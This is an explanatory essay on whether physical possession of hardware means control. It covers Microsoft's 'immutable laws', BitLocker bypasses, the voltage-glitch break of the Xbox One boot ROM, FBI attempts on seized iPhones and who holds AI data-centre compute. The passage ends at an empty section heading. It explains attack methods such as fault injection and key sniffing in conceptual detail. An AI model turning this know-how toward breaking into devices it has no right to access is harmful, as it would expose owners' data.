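# Whether control of the hardware is decisive: physical access, software and AI compute

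## What the principle claims, and what physical access gives

In computer security, physical access means being able to touch a machine, open its case, attach equipment to it, unplug it or carry it away. The *physical holder* is whoever has this access, whether or not they own the machine or the software on it. Security engineers have long treated physical access as the strongest position an attacker can have, better than having a stolen password or even an administrator's account. Their rule of thumb is that whoever has unrestricted physical access to a computer controls it, whatever its software is set up to allow.

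The rule arose with desktop computers and office servers. It is now also relevant to the machines that train and run artificial intelligence, which are expensive, concentrated in large buildings, and often held by someone other than the company whose AI runs on them. The cases that test it involve a games console, a seized phone, rented servers, data centres in a war zone and exported AI chips.

### The third immutable law

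The best-known version of the rule comes from Scott Culp of Microsoft, who published the essay *10 Immutable Laws of Security* in 2000. Microsoft's security team was investigating thousands of reports a year, and Culp wanted to explain why some of them would never lead to a patch, because the problems they described were real but came from the way computers work. His third law is that if a "bad guy" has "unrestricted physical access to your computer, it's not your computer ...".

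Culp defends the law by listing what an intruder could do. The intruder could smash the computer with a sledgehammer, or take it and hold it for ransom. He could start it from his own floppy disk and wipe the drive. A start-up password would not stop him, because he could replace the chips that enforce it. He could put the drive into another computer and read it, or copy it and try passwords at leisure. He could also swap the keyboard for one with a radio transmitter that sends him whatever the owner types.

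Raymond Chen, a Windows engineer, gave the reason in Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2020): "You can't expect Windows to protect you when it isn't even running." File permissions are rules that a running operating system enforces. An administrator still works within the system's rules, but an intruder with physical access can bypass them by starting a different operating system from a USB stick and reading and writing the old one's disk directly.

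Eight years after Culp's essay, Jesper Johansson asked in *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1* whether the laws still held. He recalled a free boot disk that could write a new administrator password into a Windows machine in a minute or two. When he demonstrated it, people asked him how to keep their users from finding out about such tools. Critics had called the third law an excuse for not fixing things, and Johansson confirmed that it was used to dismiss several vulnerability reports, including one about that boot disk.

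By 2008, full-disk encryption, which makes everything on a drive unreadable without a key, had raised the question of whether the law still held. Johansson's answer was "a firm probably". The key has to be kept somewhere, and BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, by default keeps it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in the same computer. The computer can then start without anyone's help, so a thief can turn it on and attack it through its ports and network connection. Johansson thought the law still held, but that it was the most doubtful of the first three.

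The columnist Larry Seltzer moved in the same direction. Seltzer (2003), in *No Security Without Physical Security*, told readers to ignore any alleged flaw that required physical access. By the time of Johansson's review, Seltzer (2008), in *Challenging the Immutable Laws Of Security*, allowed "clear exception cases" but thought them too inconvenient to spread soon. He was about half right, because encryption has spread but its inconvenient part, a PIN that the user types before Windows starts, is still optional. Most modern Windows PCs now turn BitLocker on automatically, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft says sure, it'll hand over your encrypted data to the FBI* (2026), and Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* gives the TPM alone as the default.

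When readers told the computer scientist Alan Woodward (2016) that encryption had weakened the law, he disagreed, pointing to experiments that recovered encryption keys from laptops with a cheap antenna, even through a wall. Those experiments show that encryption can leak, but not that possession is decisive, since an attacker behind a wall does not have the laptop.

Microsoft has been inconsistent about the third law. In his 2018 talk *Hardening with Hardware*, David Weston, the company's head of device security, put the law on a slide and followed it with "We aspire to do more", but the goal he then set covered only attackers with "casual physical access". In a brochure for Pluton, a security processor inside newer PC processors, Microsoft goes much further, claiming that information "cannot be removed" even by someone in complete possession of the PC. In Pluton's technical documentation,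 it claims only that removal is "significantly harder", a more defensible claim. The current edition of Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* keeps the third law, changing only "bad guy" to "bad actor".

The company's handling of bug reports is probably better evidence than any of these statements. In *BitUnlocker*, Alon Leviev (2025) explains that BitLocker's *threat model*, the list of attackers and methods that a design is meant to resist, includes a thief with full physical access and no passwords. Leviev and his colleagues at Microsoft found ways for such a thief to get in, and Microsoft patched them in July 2025, although Culp had told readers not to expect a patch. Microsoft now treats a way to break in through physical access as a defect to repair, at least for encrypted disks.

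### Why the rule ought to hold, and where it can fail

A general argument lies behind Culp's list of tricks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* recounts the philosopher James Moor's point that no program exists without a physical realization, whether a flash drive or a sheet of paper. Inside a computer, a program is a pattern of electric charges, magnetised spots and blown fuses. The circuits use that pattern and any inputs to produce the next pattern. Anyone who can measure the pattern can therefore copy the program, and changing the program only requires the ability to set the pattern. A password check doesn't prevent this, because the stored password and the code that compares it with what the user enters are also part of the pattern.

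As physics this is hard to dispute. As a prediction about who ends up in control, it takes three things for granted.

One assumption behind the principle is that whoever holds the hardware has everything that matters. In early 2025 the FBI had three laptops, encrypted with BitLocker, that it believed held evidence of fraud on Guam. The keys were on Microsoft's servers, and the FBI obtained them with a search warrant. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* calls this the first known case of its kind. PC Gamer reports that Microsoft gets about 20 such requests a year and cannot fulfill them when the customer has kept the key elsewhere. In the Guam case, the FBI relied on legal power over a distant company as well as possession of the laptops.

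Voting machines are another example. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, defends the rule in *It's still practically impossible to secure your computer (or voting machine)* (CITP, 2021). He once replaced a voting machine's memory chip using no tool more sophisticated than a screwdriver. He proposes that voters mark paper ballots and officials check samples of them by hand, so that someone who controls the counting machine controls only a preliminary count.

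The argument also supposes that the holder can find the relevant state and make sense of it. Encryption is meant to prevent this. A thief with an encrypted drive can read every bit on it, yet learns almost nothing without the key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tried a trillion of them a second would need some 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Culp anticipated this objection in his seventh law. He argued that strong encryption is no use if the key is kept on the computer, because the software has to be able to find the key and so an attacker always can too. This holds for keys in ordinary files, but some chips store a key that they never reveal to software. That key is still a physical object, so a laboratory might read it, but the holder needs expensive equipment and may destroy the chip in the attempt.

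And the holder has to act in time. A running computer usually keeps its disk key in working memory, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Microsoft therefore advises people who fear a skilled attacker to shut down or hibernate a laptop before it leaves their control, rather than leave it asleep. Some secrets also stop being useful, as when an employer cancels a stolen login for its office network.

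If "unrestricted" access means having enough time, skill and equipment, and the key as well, then the rule is true by definition and can't be used to predict what a particular thief, company or government could do. A defender of the rule could use that definition to dismiss all these examples as cases of restricted access, but it is more useful to ask what a given holder can do, at what price, and how soon.

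### From the silicon up

The answer depends partly on where in the machine the holder can intervene. The lowest layer is the silicon circuits, which often include tiny fuses that a manufacturer can burn once to store a number. The next layer is the *boot ROM*, the first code a chip runs when the power comes on. It is part of the silicon, so nobody can patch it later. *Firmware*, the layer above, is low-level software that is stored in the device and starts up the memory and disks. The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, runs above the firmware, divides the machine among programs and enforces permissions. Applications run on top of the operating system, and an AI model runs as one more application with a very large data file.

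Every layer depends on the ones beneath it. An operating system cannot reliably detect false information from the firmware, because it gets its information about the hardware through the firmware. Designers therefore have each layer check the next one before starting it. The check relies on a pair of *keys*, which are long, mathematically related numbers. The software's maker signs the code with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot use that key to produce a new one. On PCs, the firmware's part of this procedure is called Secure Boot.

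Such a chain has to begin with a component that nothing else checks, called the *root of trust*. If it fails, every later check is worthless. Weston complained that on Windows PCs the root of trust included the manufacturers' start-up firmware, complicated code in which researchers had found dozens of vulnerabilities.

The TPM adds a record of what actually ran. As each component loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one bit of the component changes. The TPM then updates a register:

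new value = hash(old value, fingerprint)

Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every component and the order they loaded in. BitLocker ties its key to the expected values. If someone has tampered with the start-up code, the values differ, the TPM does not release the key, and Windows requires a long recovery password.

A chip can also report such measurements to a remote party through *attestation*, in which it uses a secret key inside it to sign a statement about what it is and what it is running. The remote party checks the signature against a public key it already trusts, and usually supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can replay an old statement. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a secured MCU* describes how one family of small chips does this. Each chip generates its own keys and stores them in fuses,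 where even its most trusted firmware cannot read them, and the manufacturer sends Microsoft only the public halves. Attestation then depends on the private key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign any statement from any machine.

Disk encryption protects stored data (data at rest). It does much less for data in use, because a processor normally computes on unencrypted data and fetches it from memory chips that someone holding the machine can probe. Some processors therefore encrypt everything they send to memory and decrypt it only inside the processor. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) builds on this with a protected area of the processor that is meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator. This makes it the feature that matters most when one party holds the hardware and another owns the data.

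### Four powers and one stolen laptop

"Control" of a computer can include four separate powers: to *stop* the system, to *read* its secrets, to *alter* it so that it runs different code, and to *forge*, which means making the machine produce false evidence about itself. Culp's sledgehammer gives only the power to stop. With his keyboard and its transmitter, an attacker can only read, and only while the machine keeps running.

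Suppose a thief takes a laptop that is switched off, with BitLocker on and a PIN set. The thief can stop the laptop from working, though the owner's backups survive. The thief cannot read the data, because the drive is encrypted, and can alter the disk only in limited ways. Chen points out that someone without the key can corrupt an encrypted disk but cannot replace one of its files with a malicious version, because they don't know how to encrypt the replacement. The thief can also wipe the drive and install a new system, which leaves a working computer with none of the owner's data. If the owner's employer requires attestation before letting a laptop onto its network, the thief cannot forge it, because the chip will not sign a statement that the original, untouched system is running.

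The security firm Dolos Group tested a corporate client's laptop that had disk encryption, a TPM and a well-configured start-up process, but evidently no PIN to stop the TPM from releasing the encryption key. The key travelled from the TPM to the processor along unprotected wiring that was shared with an accessible chip on the board. Appel explains that a person with no special skill could clip a prepared device onto that chip and get the key in seconds. The attacker could then read the disk, plant software on it and get into the company's network. Appel argues that companies can fix this flaw but can't know how many others remain.

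In May 2026 an anonymous researcher published another exploit, YellowKey, which opened a drive protected by Windows 11's default BitLocker encryption "within seconds", as Ars Technica's *Zero-day exploit completely defeats default Windows 11 BitLocker protections* (2026) reported. The weakness was in the recovery environment rather than the encryption itself. This environment is a small spare copy of Windows on an unencrypted part of the disk, and it needs a way into the main drive to repair it. Adding a PIN blocked the published attack, though the researcher claimed to have an unpublished one that also defeated the PIN, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft provides mitigation for “YellowKey” BitLocker bypass flaw (CVE-2026-45585)* (2026). Microsoft released a fix in June.

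In both episodes, gaining one power gave the attacker others. Reading the disk key let the attacker alter the disk, and in general, reading an attestation key lets a holder forge attestations. Stopping the hardware, by contrast, neither requires nor reveals a secret.

Manufacturers can also protect the device itself against tampering. A *tamper-evident* device shows that someone has opened it, for instance by a broken seal. This helps only if the owner gets the device back and inspects it, so it doesn't protect against a thief who keeps it. *Tamper-resistant* construction makes the device hard to open, for example by soldering memory to the board or burying chips in resin. A *tamper-responding* device erases its secrets or disables itself when a sensor detects an intrusion. This can defeat even attackers with a laboratory and plenty of time, provided the sensor has power and detects the intrusion.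 But a clumsy or malicious holder can make the device useless by setting off the sensor, so this design makes the secrets harder to read at the expense of making the device easier to stop.

### Who holds AI compute

Large AI models run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The *chip owner* may be a cloud company, an AI developer or an investor that leases the chips out. The *data-centre operator* runs the building, including its power, cooling and physical security. The operator and owner are sometimes the same firm, but the operator may also be a landlord whose technicians work on other people's machines. The *host state* is the state whose territory the data centre is in. It has police, courts and an army, and usually some authority over the electricity supply.

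The operator is normally the physical holder in the strict sense. A chip owner on another continent has legal title and perhaps a remote login, but must ask someone on site to unplug a machine. The host state rarely handles the hardware, but it can replace the operator with its own people by court order or by force. All three can stop the machines fairly easily, the owner through its login or its contract and the others by cutting the power.

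Reading has more lasting consequences. *Model weights* are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model elsewhere, so getting the chips back does not undo the loss. If the model's developer is not one of the three holders, it has to rely on encryption, attestation and contracts to protect weights stored in someone else's building. The chip's designer may never see a chip after the sale, but it wrote the boot ROM and decided which signatures the chip accepts, and those choices stay in the silicon.

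## The Xbox One: a computer built to resist its owner

Console makers use their control over boot ROMs and signatures against their own customers. Someone who buys an Xbox owns it, keeps it at home and can open the case whenever they like, but Microsoft decides which programs it runs. Microsoft kept that control over the Xbox One for more than twelve years after the console went on sale in November 2013. David Weston called it "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", according to OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"*. In early 2026 a researcher completely broke the console's security in a way that Microsoft cannot repair.

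### Why a console maker distrusts its customers

The reason is that companies sell modern consoles for less than they cost to build and earn the difference back on games, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which covers a talk by Tony Chen. Chen had worked on Xbox security since 2011 and designed the Xbox One with the chip company AMD, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*. Slides about the first Xbox from CHES (2002), a conference on cryptographic hardware, include the assumption that a customer will buy $1,000 in games, or $200 in game services, over the console's lifetime.

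Microsoft loses that income when someone copies games, and also when someone who never pirates anything buys the console only as a cheap PC. A talk at the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, listed four things Microsoft had to fear from owners of the first Xbox. They might copy games, install Linux and use a machine sold at a loss as an ordinary computer, write their own media players and browsers, or play games whose publishers had paid Microsoft no royalties.

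Security engineers usually protect a PC's owner from outsiders, but on a console they must treat the owner as the attacker, a task 3mdeb compares to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) said that makers had more or less designed every console since the first Atari to prevent piracy, and that hackers had modified every one to allow it. He thought the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had ended this pattern. He was probably wrong about the PlayStation 4, since Kotaku's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* dates its first jailbreak (the removal of a maker's limits on what a device can run) to 2016.

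### What Microsoft built

Chen's team assumed that the owner could probe every pin on the circuit board and replace any component with a device that imitated it. They therefore assumed that anything the processor read from flash storage, the hard drive, the disc drive or even working memory could be false. They trusted only the main chip, because its circuits were so small that altering them would cost more than it was worth.

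Chen presented this as a judgement about price. Some attacks on the silicon would get past almost any defence, but they needed equipment that chip manufacturers use for analysis, which costs thousands of dollars. Microsoft wanted breaking a console to cost more than ten games, or about $600. According to 3mdeb, Chen also described a group that had spent more than that. They bought several Xboxes, stripped a chip layer by layer to map its circuits, and worked out where to drill.

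Because the Xbox One's design treated the circuit board as untrusted, it also didn't need to detect tampering there. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) complain in *SoK* that research on detecting altered circuit boards often cites console "modchips" (add-on chips that defeat the maker's restrictions) as its motivation, yet rarely discusses security architecture. The Xbox One's protection came mostly from its architecture. The chip decrypted a game internally, then encrypted it again with a different key before sending it to memory, so someone tapping the memory chips would collect only scrambled data.

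A small security processor inside the main chip started before the processors that run games. Its boot ROM was the root of trust for a start-up chain in which each stage verified and decrypted the next. Chen's team made each key available only at the stage that needed it. The hardware allowed access to the most valuable key, which 3mdeb calls the global key, only while the boot ROM was running, then blocked it until the next restart. A hacker who later took over the operating system would therefore be too late to find it. The system software was stored in read-only files that updates replaced whole, and restarting the console returned it to a known state. Fuses in the chip stopped an owner from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw.

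RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract for a talk on the hack that eventually broke the console, describes the layers above the boot ROM as "disposable". The keys changed between versions, so breaking one version did not help anyone decrypt the next. Microsoft had a chance to use this in 2024, when Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released an exploit called Collateral Damage. It gave users full control of the compartment where apps run but did not allow piracy, according to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) reports that Microsoft patched the flaw and withdrew the app that the exploit used as its entry point.

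Microsoft could not do the same for the boot ROM. It kept that code very small, at about 19 kilobytes of instructions, and reviewed it heavily. Chen said a bug there was the one software mistake Microsoft could not recover from, according to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*.

### Making a correct program go wrong

*Fault injection*, or *glitching*, makes a processor run correct code incorrectly, so the attacker doesn't need a bug. A processor represents ones and zeros as voltages, and its transistors need a steady supply of power to switch correctly. If an attacker cuts the power for a fraction of a millionth of a second, some transistors fail to switch in time, and a zero appears where there should be a one. The wrong bit may change a number, turn one instruction into another or make the processor skip a step. When the power returns, the processor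 continues from the wrong state. A cut that is too long restarts the chip, and one that is too short has no effect.

Suppose a program contains the instruction "if the signature is invalid, stop". An attacker without the maker's private key cannot produce a valid signature. But if the processor skips that instruction, it runs the unsigned code even though the attacker has not broken the cryptography.

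Microsoft had learned this from its previous console, the Xbox 360. By 2011 the known ways of running unapproved code on it all relied on two old versions of its system software, which newer consoles could not start. The people who then broke it explain in Free60's *Reset Glitch Hack* that its most privileged code seemed to have no other usable flaws, but that the console was not designed to withstand glitching. Most of the hacking community thought such an attack would be too difficult or too expensive, according to slides from the University of Arizona, until a hacker known as GliGli tried it. The attack pulsed the processor's reset line too briefly to restart it. Hackaday's *A Robust Guide To The Xbox 360 Glitch Hack* (2024) explains that the processor kept running but misbehaved, and that with good timing it did so during the security check. The Xbox 360 was less than six years old and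 still on sale, and walshy007 wrote in *Xbox 360 Reset Hack Yields Unsigned Code Execution* that the attack worked on every model then current.

Microsoft designed the Xbox One to prevent that attack. Owners had no reset pin to pulse and no way to slow the processor. Microsoft also disabled the diagnostic signals that would have shown how far start-up had progressed. The boot ROM paused for random lengths of time, so a given instruction ran at a different moment on every start. The CyberSec Guru reports that these pauses made up about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions the boot ROM executed.

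### The break of 2026

Markus Gaasedelen, a researcher known for his work on the first Xbox, started on the problem in early 2024. He had never glitched hardware before, according to The CyberSec Guru. He named the result Bliss and presented it at the RE//verse 2026 security conference.

He could observe almost nothing in the boot ROM directly, so he measured the chip's power use and other electrical side effects until he could tell roughly what the chip was doing. He then automated the search for the right moment to drop the voltage. His equipment restarted the console repeatedly, tried a slightly different moment each time and recorded what happened. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* puts these searches at about 100,000 to several million restarts.

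The finished attack drops the voltage twice during a single start. The first drop comes while the boot ROM is setting up memory protection, the hardware that confines each part of the start-up code to its own area of memory. It makes the processor leave that routine early, so the protection never comes on. The second drop comes shortly afterwards, as the boot ROM copies data from flash storage, whose contents the owner controls. It makes the processor treat some of that data as the address of its next instruction and jump to code the owner has put there. Because memory protection is off, that code is not confined to a small area of memory and can take over the security processor before the boot ROM has checked any signatures.

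Each fault succeeds about once in a hundred tries, so both succeed together about once in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

After a failed try, the attacker has to do little more than restart the console. At these odds, 10,000 restarts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 46,000 give 99%. The CyberSec Guru says the attack took between one and 30 minutes to succeed. *"Kırılamaz" denilen Xbox One 13 yıl sonra kırıldı*, from the Turkish site DonanımHaber, gives a success rate of about one in a million, but that fits badly with those times. Averaging one success every half hour would take more than 500 restarts a second at that rate, compared with about six at one in 10,000.

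Finding the attack took two years of work and required oscilloscopes, but anyone who can solder wires to the motherboard and remove some of its capacitors can repeat it with a microcontroller and a few other cheap parts.

The owner of a hacked Xbox One can read and alter everything on it. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, quotes a summary that calls the hack a "complete compromise" because it lets unsigned code run at every level and allows the games and firmware to be decrypted. An owner who controls the security processor can probably also forge the measurements used to show that the console is unmodified, since that processor takes them. But neither Schneier nor Semiconductor Engineering reports anyone passing off a modified Xbox as a genuine one on Microsoft's online service.

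Microsoft can't change the boot ROM with an update, and anything else it sends to the console would load after the attacker has taken over. The attack works only on the original 2013 model. By the end of 2014 Microsoft had switched on monitors in the chip that detect sudden voltage drops, according to The CyberSec Guru, and Weston's 2018 slides mention glitch protection in the later Xbox One X. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the monitors as well. The same concern applies to proposed off-switches for AI chips.

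### Whether the break came in time to matter

The Xbox One hack clearly supports Culp's law. Microsoft designed the chip with AMD, planned for a hostile owner from the beginning and could learn from two earlier Xboxes that hackers had broken, but someone with physical access to the console still defeated its security. Pure Xbox quotes Gaasedelen on how much depended on a single component: "if we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything."

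Microsoft needed piracy to cost more than it was worth while the Xbox One and its games were selling. It had not set out to make a console that nobody could ever break, and by 2026 it had replaced the Xbox One with newer machines. TechSpot says the practical threat to the company may be limited.

In September 2026 hackers released a jailbreak that let practically any PlayStation 5 use full game libraries without payment, according to *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* (Barr, 2026). Sony could respond with patches, and required owners to install them if they wanted to play online. Even so, the jailbreak probably threatened more income than the unrepairable Xbox One hack, because the PlayStation 5 was still on sale, *Grand Theft Auto VI* was still to come, and owners did not need a soldering iron.

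The twelve years it took to break the Xbox One also make it look stronger than it was. The work took one person about two years, though AI helped him build software models of the chip. It had not been done sooner mainly because no one was willing to do it. The PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One by two to one, and from 2016 Microsoft let owners install their own apps and emulators through an official Developer Mode. Kotaku relays the argument that this removed most people's reason to break in. The argument seems good, and if it is right, Microsoft got some of its security by giving owners part of what they wanted.

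The target of ten games also has a weakness, because someone pays for the research only once, and each further console then needs only parts and labour. The parts already cost far less than $600. Labour is still the obstacle. By the time of *Achieving Bliss Part 1*, the hobbyist Torus had worked on the attack more or less continuously since March but had reproduced only a preparatory glitch that turns the diagnostic signals back on. A modchip that automated the timing, which TechSpot mentions as a possibility, would remove much of that labour.

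Even then, an owner who wanted to run unapproved software would have to modify their own console. The need to open each machine separately protected Microsoft's control over millions of other consoles, but it doesn't protect a secret that all of them share. Once someone has decrypted a game on one Xbox, anyone can copy the file.

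## A seized iPhone the FBI could not open

In January 2026 the FBI took an iPhone from a journalist's home, and nearly three months later it still could not open the phone. An iPhone's encryption depends partly on a passcode, which the phone doesn't store and its owner may never have written down. By contrast, every secret that protected the Xbox One was inside the console, so an owner with enough patience could reach it.

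### The search and what it yielded

Hannah Natanson, who covers the federal government for the *Washington Post*, gathered almost 1,200 confidential sources in 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). Most of them wrote to her on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she used on both her phone and her computer. Prosecutors believed that Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor with a top-secret clearance, had passed her classified documents. William Porter, a magistrate judge, rejected their first drafts of a search warrant, then approved one limited to material from or about Perez-Lugones. The next morning, 14 January 2026, agents seized her phone, two laptops, a portable drive, a voice recorder and a running watch.

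The phone was switched on and charging (Brodkin, 2026, *FBI stymied by Apple's Lockdown Mode after seizing journalist's iPhone*). The FBI's forensic unit, the Computer Analysis Response Team (CART), got nothing from it. *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the government's explanation: "Because the iPhone was in Lockdown mode, CART could not extract that device." Apple offers Lockdown Mode to people who fear spyware that attacks over the internet, but it also blocks some wired connections while the phone is locked, including those that forensic tools rely on (Shelton, *The FBI tried to break into a reporter's phone*).

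Agents opened Natanson's work laptop much more easily, by telling her to put her index finger on its fingerprint reader. They then photographed and made audio recordings of the Signal conversations on it, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which studied the court filing. Signal can show the same conversations on a phone and a linked computer, so the iPhone's lock probably protected less than it seemed to.

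A week after the search, Porter ordered the government to keep the devices but not examine their contents. In February he ruled that the court would look for the relevant files itself, and District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld that ruling in a second *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on 4 May. Porter's *Order* (2026) of 9 April let CART technicians who had no part in the investigation resume making readable copies. The same day, prosecutors told him they could not get into the phone because they did not have the PIN, according to The Spokesman-Review's *DOJ presses for its own search of Post reporter's phone, laptops*. Porter began reading the other material on 18 May. By the time of his 26 May order, he had finished with the voice recorder, and the technicians were still working on the watch.

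The government has given two reasons for its failure, Lockdown Mode and the missing PIN. Both can be true, since anyone with the PIN could have unlocked the phone even in Lockdown Mode. But nobody has shown that CART's tools would have worked on the same phone with Lockdown Mode off, so the case is only moderate evidence that the setting works. It is also a limited test of the FBI's abilities, because the FBI had one week before a judge interrupted the work.

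### A key made from two secrets

Apple describes the phone's encryption in its *Apple Platform Security* guide. The phone encrypts its files, and the keys to most personal data are themselves locked with a key that the phone has to work out afresh from two inputs:

key = function(passcode, device secret)

The device secret is a 256-bit number in the chip's fuses, where no software can read it, and Apple says it keeps no record of the number. Someone who copies the phone's storage onto a faster computer still lacks one of the two inputs, so they have to try passcodes on the original phone, at whatever speed it allows.

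Apple makes that speed low on purpose. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, repeats the calculation so many times that each guess takes about 80 milliseconds. The owner doesn't notice the delay, but it adds up for someone trying every code. For six digits, the sum is:

1,000,000 × 0.08 seconds = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

| Passcode | Possible codes | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
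| 4 digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 22 hours |
| 6 lowercase letters and digits | 2.2 billion | 5.5 years |
| 8 lowercase letters and digits | 2.8 trillion | about 7,000 years |

On average an attacker finds a random code halfway through, and people often choose codes that are far from random.

At this rate, an attacker with unlimited guesses can expect to find a six-digit passcode within a day. The passcode is safe only because the Secure Enclave also limits the number of guesses. After a few mistakes it imposes longer and longer waits, and after ten it refuses any more, or erases the phone if the owner has chosen that option. Ten guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If an attacker defeats the limit, a longer code would still take more time to guess.

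A laboratory that read the device secret out of the silicon would get around both the limit and the delay, and could spread the guessing over as many computers as it liked. A thousand computers, each only as fast as the phone, would try every six-digit code in 80 seconds and every six-character code in two days, but eight characters would take about seven years. Nobody has publicly done this to a recent iPhone. Each phone has its own secret, so the laboratory would have to repeat the extraction for each phone.

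The iPhone has had a security failure comparable to the Xbox One's. In 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a boot ROM flaw in every model from the iPhone 4s to the iPhone X. Apple could not patch the flaw, and anyone holding one of those phones could make it run unapproved code. But on models with a Secure Enclave, that code alone could not decrypt the owner's files, because decryption also required the passcode. A console can't be protected this way. It has to play games for whoever switches it on, so everything needed to decrypt them must already be inside.

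### What a locked phone keeps in memory

An iPhone's passcode protects data best after the phone starts up and before anyone enters the code, while the keys to nearly all the owner's data are still encrypted. Forensic examiners call this state "before first unlock". Once the owner enters the passcode, the phone, like a running laptop, keeps many of those keys in memory so that apps can work in the background, even after the screen locks again. The phone discards the keys to the most sensitive files within seconds of locking, but by default the files of third-party apps stay readable until it restarts. An attacker who finds the phone in this second state, "after first unlock", may not need the passcode, because a software flaw that gives access to the running system can be enough.

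Natanson's phone was on when agents found it, so it was probably in the more exposed state. Since late 2024, iPhones with current software have restarted themselves after three days without being unlocked, which ends that state. If hers was up to date, CART's best chance of opening it ended around 17 January, before Porter had ordered anything.

Her laptop shows the same difference. The security researcher Runa Sandvik told the Columbia Journalism Review that a Mac's disk encryption takes effect only when the machine is completely off. A Mac that has just started also requires the password, and a fingerprint will not unlock it. If Natanson had shut down her work laptop the evening before, her finger would not have opened it at six in the morning. The Freedom of the Press Foundation now advises journalists to switch their computers off at night, because raids often come before dawn.

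### The phone from San Bernardino

Ten years earlier, the FBI had opened a phone that it first said it could not open. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. One of them, Syed Farook, left behind a locked iPhone 5c that belonged to his employer, the county. The FBI didn't want to guess the passcode, because ten wrong guesses might have erased the phone's data.

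In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write a version of its system software without the guess limits. The FBI couldn't write its own, because an iPhone accepts only software signed with Apple's private key, another secret that the phone did not contain. Apple refused, and both sides prepared to argue the case in court. The FBI then paid a third party for a way in and dropped the case, as *Government withdraws from New York iPhone unlocking case* recounts. Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000. In 2021 the *Washington Post* identified the seller as Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm, and reported that its method started from a flaw in the code that handled accessories plugged into the phone. Lockdown Mode now blocks much of that route on a locked phone.

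The FBI may have overpaid. Later in 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, published *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, in which he got past the guess limit on the same model with cheap parts from electronics shops. The FBI's director, James Comey, had said that this approach did not work. The iPhone 5c had no Secure Enclave, and it recorded wrong guesses in its main storage chip, which a skilled person could remove. Skorobogatov copied that chip, made six guesses, and put the original contents back, so that the phone had no record of having been wrong. Each round took about 90 seconds:

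10,000 codes ÷ 6 per round × 90 seconds ≈ 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours

He still had to make every guess on the phone's own processor, because of the secret fused into it. The encryption worked as Apple intended, but the phone kept its count of wrong guesses in storage that someone holding the phone could rewrite. Tony Chen's team had assumed an Xbox owner would do the same kind of rewriting. In iPhones released from autumn 2020 onwards, a small tamper-resistant chip keeps the count and also stores a number that the phone needs for decryption. After too many wrong guesses the chip erases that number, and restoring the main storage doesn't bring it back.

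### Buying a way in

Police forces can now buy tools for opening phones instead of commissioning a method for each one. The sellers include Cellebrite, an Israeli firm, and Magnet Forensics, which sells a tool called Graykey. These companies look for flaws in phones and keep them secret, while Apple tries to find and repair the same flaws. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the companies' own research indicates that newer phones with current software are harder for them to open.

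Leaked documents give a rough idea of how far unlocking tools lag behind Apple's updates. In April 2024 Cellebrite listed locked iPhones on iOS 17.4, which Apple had released the month before, as still under research. According to a Graykey document leaked that November, the tool could extract only partial data from phones on the first versions of iOS 18. Both documents are old, and neither company publishes its current capabilities. Apple has also had to catch up. In February 2025 it fixed a flaw that let someone holding a locked iPhone turn off its block on USB accessories, and said that attackers might already have used the flaw against particular people. Lockdown Mode's block on accessories is also software and could have flaws of its own.

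A seized phone stops receiving updates, which gives whoever holds it an advantage over Apple, because a software flaw that a researcher finds two years later will still be there. 404 Media's *FBI Couldn't Get into WaPo Reporter's iPhone Because It Had Lockdown Mode*, the first report of CART's failure, included the qualifier "at least for now". But waiting has drawbacks. A phone that has restarted holds fewer usable keys, so many flaws give access to less. Perez-Lugones, who has pleaded not guilty, is due to go on trial on 22 February, according to Newsmax's *Judge Orders Release in Leak Case Involving WashPost Reporter* (2026). Opening the phone after the verdict will not help the prosecution. Investigators also alleged that he and Natanson had set their messages to delete themselves after a day, so little may be left to find.

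### Getting the secret from a person

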